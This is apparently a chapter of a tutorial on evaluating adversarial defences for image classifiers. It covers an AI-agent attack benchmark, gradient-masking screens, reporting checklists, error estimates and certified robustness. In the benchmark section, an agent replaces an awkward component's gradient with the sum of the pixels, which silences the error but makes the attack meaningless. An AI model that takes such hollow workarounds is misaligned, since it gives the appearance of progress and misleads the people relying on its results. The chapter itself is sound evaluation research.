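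Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. They prefer to show the full range of accuracies, because a single count hides partial progress. Some correct results also count as failures. One of the 51 defences is the adversarially trained network with pre-training described earlier, which has a clean accuracy of 88.7% on the benchmark. An attack would have to reduce its accuracy below 44.4%, but an outside evaluation with 1,000 restarts only reduced it to 52.9%. Even an excellent agent would therefore probably score less than 100%.

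### Results from 2025

The paper first appeared in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported newer results in the conference version that July. All the named models are from Anthropic.

| Agent | Version of the paper | Teaching versions broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July | 79% | 30% |
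| Several agents combined | July | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate. The March paper's text gives 6 of 51, which is nearer 12%, while a figure caption gives 9.

The combined result should be compared with the share of defences that at least one agent had broken in March, not with the 21% for a single agent. That share was 83% of the teaching versions (20 of 24) and 27% of the real defences (14 of 51). If the July figure counts defences in the same way, the share of real defences broken rose from 27% to 37% in four months.

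The older Sonnet could have done better than the newer one on the teaching versions by chance, because there are so few of them. The gap between teaching versions and real defences is harder to attribute to chance, because it is large for every agent in the table.

### Where the agents got stuck

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Asking a model to write an attack directly also failed, even with eight attempts, and letting it debug its code 30 times broke only three. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps:

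1. Rewrite the defence as a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has gradients.
3. Run FGSM, to see whether the gradient is a useful direction.
4. Extend the attack to PGD.

The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, on which each agent completed each step. Judging success on the first three steps is partly subjective.

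| Step completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Working function | 15 | 31 |
| Gradients | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 6 | 11 |

The newer model failed on 40 defences, and for 20 of those it never produced a working function. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into array operations. With some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct function but rejected it because its outputs did not exactly match the original's.

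No agent broke any of the sixteen defences that use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 11 of 35, or 31%.

The remaining failures had more to do with the attack itself. The agent got stuck at the second step on nine defences, almost always because a component had no obvious differentiable substitute. Another nine had gradients that were useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case, the agent wrapped the awkward component in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient, which removed the error message but gave the attack no information about the classifier. When PGD then failed because of misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

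Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more defences than Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost entirely because it got more of them running. Of the defences they got running, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of 15 (40%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 31 (35%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet may still be better at designing attacks, since the extra defences it got running may have been harder. The results suggest that much of the gap between teaching versions and real defences comes from untidy code rather than stronger protection.

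Models trained to reason at length did worse in this setup, and so did an agent that received advice from such a model after every five actions. Earlier work had found that these models need a different kind of agent program, so the worse results may be due more to the program than to the models.

### Had the models read the answers?

Several of the 51 defences have published breaks, and a language model may have seen the attack paper or its code in training. Carlini and colleagues are not very worried about this because success rates were low and giving the model the attack paper did not raise them significantly.

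The second reason is stronger, but it applies only to those models. A model that can turn an attack paper into working code would benefit from having read it. The first reason shows that any memorised attacks weren't enough for a high score, but some successes could still come from recall. For example, agents broke Mixup Inference and k-Winners-Take-All, and Tramèr and colleagues had published attacks on both in 2020. A score on this benchmark may therefore overstate how well an agent would do on a new defence. Defences published after a model's training data ends would give a cleaner test.

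### Since 2025

No one appears to have published results for 2026 models on this benchmark. In March 2026, its public page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no models newer than those in the March 2025 paper.

The 2025 figures almost certainly understate what current agents can do. Most of the failures occurred in working with unfamiliar code, and agents have since become much better at that. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) also reported that an agent had designed new gradient-based attack algorithms for language models that clearly outperformed existing ones. This undercuts the view of Yao and colleagues in 2021 that full automation could not produce truly new attacks. But improving an attack against a clear score is a different task from working out why an unfamiliar image defence has misleading gradients. Only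 a new run of the benchmark would show how much agents have improved at the second task.

The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so anyone proposing a new defence can afford to run several of them on it before publishing.

### Screening a classifier before attacking it

AUTO-ART, the test program that Talluri released in April 2026, tries to save time with two quick measurements before any full attack. The first is the average size of the gradient over $N$ images:

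$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i)\|_2$$

The program treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of gradient masking. It also checks for a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and for gradients that change a lot when the program adds a little noise to the image. It flags the classifier if at least two of these three signs are present.

Talluri reports that this detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking (92%). But Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach that rate on the same 12 cases, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would do on new ones. Even if a fresh test also detected 11 of 12, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 62%.

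The rule also looks wrong for some kinds of masking. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so $G$ is zero, well below the threshold. Adding noise leaves the gradient at zero too. Only the black-box comparison could then indicate masking, and the program needs more than one sign to flag the classifier. Talluri acknowledges that the gradient measure is less informative for non-differentiable components.

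The second measurement predicts robustness without running an attack. It uses the features just before the network's last layer, and compares the average distance between the centres of different classes, $d_{\text{between}}$, with the average distance of images from their own class's centre, $d_{\text{within}}$:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

If the centres are 10 units apart and images lie 3 units from their own centre, $R$ is 0.7. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, ranking by $R$ put about 91% of pairs of networks in the same order as ranking by AutoAttack (Kendall's τ = 0.82). Talluri says that measuring $R$ takes about a thirtieth as long as running AutoAttack.

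Ten networks are a small sample, and all of them came from a leaderboard of defences that AutoAttack had already tested. The measurement also uses only clean images. An ordinary network can separate clean images of different classes very well and still have no robust accuracy, and the results from these ten networks don't show whether $R$ would reveal such a network.

The program flagged two of the ten networks for masking, and these were the two least robust, with 60.27% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. A low score under a strong attack isn't evidence of masking, so the program may have just picked out weaker networks. These measurements could help a developer decide which of many similar networks to test first, but they can't replace attacking each one.

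### When an agent fails to break a defence

A successful attack is easy to verify, whether a person or an agent wrote it, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. The table compares the lowest accuracy that any of the March 2025 agents reached with the results of human-designed attacks from earlier sections. The benchmark's versions of the defences may differ slightly from the ones that people attacked, so only large differences matter.

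| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | Best agent | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 94.0% | no result | under 0.5% |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | no result | 17% or 39%, depending on the count |

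Agents can also fail to break a defence even when the attack requires only a tiny change. In a 2024 post titled *yet another broken defense*, Carlini describes breaking one defence three times, twice after its designers had tried to fix it. Each break required changing one line of code. The defence was almost certainly SABRE, which tries to filter out adversarial noise. The benchmark includes three versions of SABRE. Agents reduced the accuracy of two to 3.1% and 18.6%, but left the third at 99.2%.

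An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness unless the agent has a good record on similar defences, preferably ones that it can't have read about. As a rough example, suppose that nine in ten new defences are breakable and that an agent breaks half of the breakable ones, which is somewhat better than the combined agents' 37% on all 51. After the agent fails, the chance that the defence is breakable falls only from 90% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the agent could break 95% of breakable defences, the chance would fall to 31%.

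The log of the attempt matters as much as the final accuracy. If the agent never got the code running, its failure is no evidence of robustness at all. If it did run an attack, a person still needs to check several things:

- **The classifier.** The agent's rewritten version should have the same clean accuracy as the original and include every component. For a random defence, the comparison has to use averages over many runs.
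- **The goal.** The agent's test for success should match the threat model. An agent attacking a network with dummy classes could easily make the same mistake as AutoAttack.
- **The gradients.** Any substitute that the agent wrote for a component needs reading line by line.
- **The attack's strength.** The agent's attack should find planted adversarial examples. It also helps to give the same agent a defence of a similar kind that people have already broken. If it fails on that one too, its failure on the new defence says very little.

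## Reporting a robustness result

A robustness figure is an upper bound, so readers need to know how hard the evaluator tried to lower it and need enough detail to try themselves. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines include a checklist for this, and each item would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. They also warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, while the network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest at the time, does not pass them all.

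### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench has turned some of this advice into entry rules. It accepts only classifiers that a standard attack can test fairly, and Croce and colleagues give a reason for each of its three exclusions:

- **Zero gradients.** Gradient attacks fail, gradient-free ones are weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute chosen for each defence.
- **Random steps.** EOT is sometimes not enough, and robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
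- **An optimisation loop at prediction time.** Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually have to design a loss by hand.

These rules exclude most purifiers, whether or not they work. Croce and colleagues accept that this could discourage research on such designs, but they prefer reliable figures to a complete list.

A new entry needs a public paper and the network's weights, which the designers may share privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They mark entries without weights as unverified and may later remove them.

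AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000) after the gradient attacks have finished. The maintainers added this warning because of a k-Winners-Take-All network whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%.

The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each network by its lowest known accuracy. Three of the entries on RobustBench add a component to an existing robust network:

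| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A block that solves a differential equation, on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each network turned out to be less robust than the original under a stronger attack, although its added component had seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the third network, transferring adversarial images made against the original network was enough.

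This confirms the earlier doubt about MeanSparse's gain, which was false. The plain WideResNet-94-16 now leads the leaderboard. Anyone who adds a component to a robust network, as Wang did with a new final layer, should expect readers to ask for the same kind of test.

### What to report, in order

1. **The threat model.** The CIFAR-10 example in the first section shows what to include.
2. **Clean accuracy.** The complete defence should be running. If it can reject images, a curve should show how clean accuracy falls as it rejects more of them.
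3. **The worst case for each image.** With $A$ for the set of attacks, and $a(x_i)$ for the image that attack $a$ makes from $x_i$, the figure to report is
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$
This is at or below the accuracy under the best single attack. It also prevents unhelpful comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.
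4. **Settings.** Readers need the loss, steps, step size, restarts and random draws for each attack, and how the evaluator chose the images. Software versions matter too. Croce and colleagues found that a different version of a library could change clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points.
5. **Convergence.** The report should include the plot of accuracy against steps and the result of doubling them.
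6. **Accuracy against budget.** The curve should continue until accuracy reaches zero. For attacks that look for the smallest successful change, the median size of that change is more useful than a success rate. It also has a natural ceiling. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is under 9, so no defence can truthfully claim more.
7. **Adaptive attacks.** The report should say which part of the defence each attack targeted, and should include the attacks that failed. A new attack should first break a defence that is already known to be weak. For a random defence, the attack should also succeed when the draws are fixed.
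8. **Code and weights.** These should be the exact weights used in the tests, with a one-line command that classifies an image. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as they did evaluating them.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. They want authors to quote the lowest published accuracy for each earlier defence they compare with. If a defence's original paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the figure to quote is 80%.

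*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) asks for the same adaptive standard in tests of language-model defences.

### How much could be chance?

If an attack leaves a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly classified, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for a robust accuracy of 11.3% on 100 images, and about 0.43 points for 75.28% on 10,000 images. Two standard errors either side of 11.3% gives a range of about 5% to 18%. That is precise enough to refute a claim of 62%, but not to rank the defence against one that scores 14%. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack breaks all 100 images, the formula gives an error of zero, but the attack could still fail on up to about 3% of similar images.

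Randomised defences add a second source of error. Zhang and colleagues report their 11.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs. All ten runs used the same 100 images, so the standard deviation reflects only variation from the random draws.

Subtracting squares separates the two sources of error, if the random draws affect each image independently. The choice of images contributes $\sqrt{3.2^2 - 2.5^2}$, or about 2 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the error from the draws to $2.5/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.8$ points, which gives a combined error of about 2.1. Even a thousand runs would leave the combined error at about 2, so after ten runs, adding images helps more than adding runs.

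Repeated runs matter much less for deterministic classifiers. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points.

**Two classifiers tested on the same images need a paired comparison.** Most images are easy for both or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which is better. If $b$ images survive only on the first classifier and $c$ only on the second, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

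$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With MeanSparse, 157 more of the 10,000 images were classified correctly under AutoAttack, a gain of 1.57 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 0.62 points for this gain. If 257 images were classified correctly only with MeanSparse and 100 only without it, the paired standard error would be 0.19 points, and the gain would be more than eight times that.

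The gain was still false. Standard errors measure luck in the choice of images, and they can't show that an attack was too weak.

Wang's evaluation has both problems. To save computation, it used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, left out FAB and cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40. Wang estimates that this raised accuracies by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench. The smallest reported gain, from 42.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-100, is ten images out of 2,500. Chance could easily explain that gain if 35 images went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, which gives a standard error of 0.31 points, but probably not if ten went from wrong to right and none the other way. Wang gives only the percentages, so readers can't tell how many images changed in each direction.

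Wang argues that the comparisons are fair because every network faced the same shortened attack. That is true only if the shorter attack misses about as many adversarial examples on each network, which is doubtful when one network masks its gradients. A shortened test is fine during development, but its results aren't comparable with leaderboard figures.

### An attack that broke its own rules

An evaluator can also make a defence look too weak. The first re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere reported almost no remaining robustness. Its attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but after the first round, that image was the previous round's output instead of the original photograph.

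The changes therefore added up, and Fort measured a change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds the change could have reached 160/255, and one published example shows a change of about 83/255, which is plainly visible.

Fort, who had co-designed the defence, found the error in December 2024. Fort had written a separate version of the attack that tracked the size of the changes, got different results, and then read the original team's code. The team quickly confirmed the mistake and thanked Fort in the corrected paper. The corrected attack still reduced the defence's accuracy to about 11%.

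Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original defence and data. For an L∞ budget, such a script needs only a few lines:

```
for each test image x with label y:
    z = load the saved adversarial image
    stop with an error if max(|z - x|) > 8/255 + 0.000001
    stop with an error if any value in z is below 0 or above 1
    count the image as robust if classifier(z) == y
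```

The script must load `x` from the dataset, because a copy saved by the attack could contain the same mistake. The small allowance covers rounding error. For a randomised defence, the last line needs many draws per image.

The RobustBench library does part of this automatically. After an attack, it prints the largest change to any colour value, which should be 0.03137 or less for a budget of 8/255.

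### What robustness costs

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with a standard network's. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 robust networks that RobustBench listed in four categories. The table shows the average differences in percentage points.

| Category | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best standard model | Against the same architecture |
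|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The third column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness because the best standard models often have better architectures. The last column is fairer because it uses only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a standard accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

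The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on the baseline. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench's copy scores 94.78%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy loses 3.6 points against the first baseline and 2.3 against the second. The best baseline is a standard network that the same team trained on the same data as the robust one.

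Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Take the 96.0% network, assume that it fails on every attacked image, and compare it with the robust one, which keeps 67.31% under attack. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust network makes fewer errors when

$$67.31\,q > 3.56\,(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is above about 5%. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Carlini and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Where attacks are very rare and not especially harmful, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

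Average robust accuracy can also hide differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely by class and was particularly low for "deer" under L∞ attacks.

### Other kinds of change

A result at 8/255 in L∞ covers only that kind of change. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including L2 and L∞ changes, shifts in colour, and small distortions of shape. Each type was run at 20 strengths, making 180 attacks per network.

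Some of those attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each accuracy with the best that any network achieves against the same attack:

$$\text{competitiveness ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of this network}}{\text{best accuracy against this attack}}$$

In practice, the best accuracy against an attack is estimated by training networks against that attack. A network that scores 40% where the best scores 50% has a ratio of 80%. If it scores 5% against another attack where the best also scores 50%, its ratio there is 10%. The average ratio is 45% and the worst is 10%, so both need reporting.

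The networks did fairly well on average, but each network did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most. Worst-case accuracy depends partly on how strong the strongest attack settings are, but the result still shows that none of these defences offered general protection.

Dai and colleagues also measure how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. A network trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50 should not fail suddenly at 0.51.

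Adversarially trained networks can also be less accurate than standard ones under natural changes such as fog. In an example from the RobustBench library, a standard network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

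The tests should match the claim. For a defence against L∞ changes alone, testing one or two other norms gives useful extra information. If the designers claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing on rotations, shifts, common corruptions and random noise, none of which the network should have trained on. If the claim covers several norms together, an image counts as robust only if the attacks under every one of those norms fail.

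### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified defences have a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, so a better attack can't overturn the result. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures, which differ by only 40 test images.

The certified network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues noted that certified defences had not reached the robustness of adversarial training. Useful proofs of robustness usually require a network designed for them.

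Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, works with larger networks. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$ under normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no L2 change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote's true winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so it can't move many of them into another class.

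Nobody can measure $p$ exactly, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least 0.993, and $R$ is about $2.46\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the guarantee covers changes to the image up to an L2 distance of about 0.62. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but makes the images harder to classify. Each prediction also takes 1,000 runs of the network.

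An L2 guarantee covers only a small part of the usual L∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 colour values by the same amount gives an L2 norm about 55 times that amount. A radius of 0.62 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 0.011 per value, or just under 3/255.

Carlini and colleagues also point out that the proofs cover only particular images, usually those in the test set. They don't guarantee anything about a new image, although high certified accuracy on a random sample is good evidence about similar images. A proof also assumes that the code implements the mathematics correctly, so running an attack is still worthwhile. If the attack succeeds within the certified radius, the code probably has a mistake.

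### A model report

The defence and all the figures below are invented. The defence is an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that first rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker wants any wrong label, may change each colour value by up to 8/255, and knows the weights, the code and the rounding step. The defence has no random steps. |
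| Clean accuracy | 92.1% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The same network scores 92.4% without rounding. A standard network that we trained on the same data scores 95.8%. |
| Robust accuracy | **66.0%**, counting an image only if it survives every attack below. The standard error is 0.47 points. |
| Standard attack | The full AutoAttack leaves 69.8%. It printed a warning because Square broke 61 images that the gradient attacks had missed. |
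| Adaptive attacks | Auto-PGD with BPDA, treating the rounding as if it returned its input, leaves 66.1%. Transfer from the network without rounding leaves 66.9%. |
| Settings | Both adaptive attacks used cross-entropy and targeted DLR with nine target classes, 100 steps and five restarts. The code lists all software versions. |
| Convergence | Doubling the steps to 200 broke four more images, which the 66.0% includes. |
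| Accuracy against budget | 80.9% at 4/255, 66.0% at 8/255, 30.5% at 16/255, 2.1% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. |
| Effect of the rounding | The network without rounding keeps 66.4% under the same attacks. Of the images on which the two differ, 110 survive only with rounding and 150 only without. The difference is −0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.16. Rounding does not improve robustness. |
| Other changes | 58.7% at an L2 budget of 0.5. We did not test rotations or colour shifts and make no claim about them. |
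| Guarantee | None. A stronger attack could lower the 66.0%. |
| Files | Code, weights, all 10,000 attacked images and a separate checking script. The largest change it found was 0.03137. |
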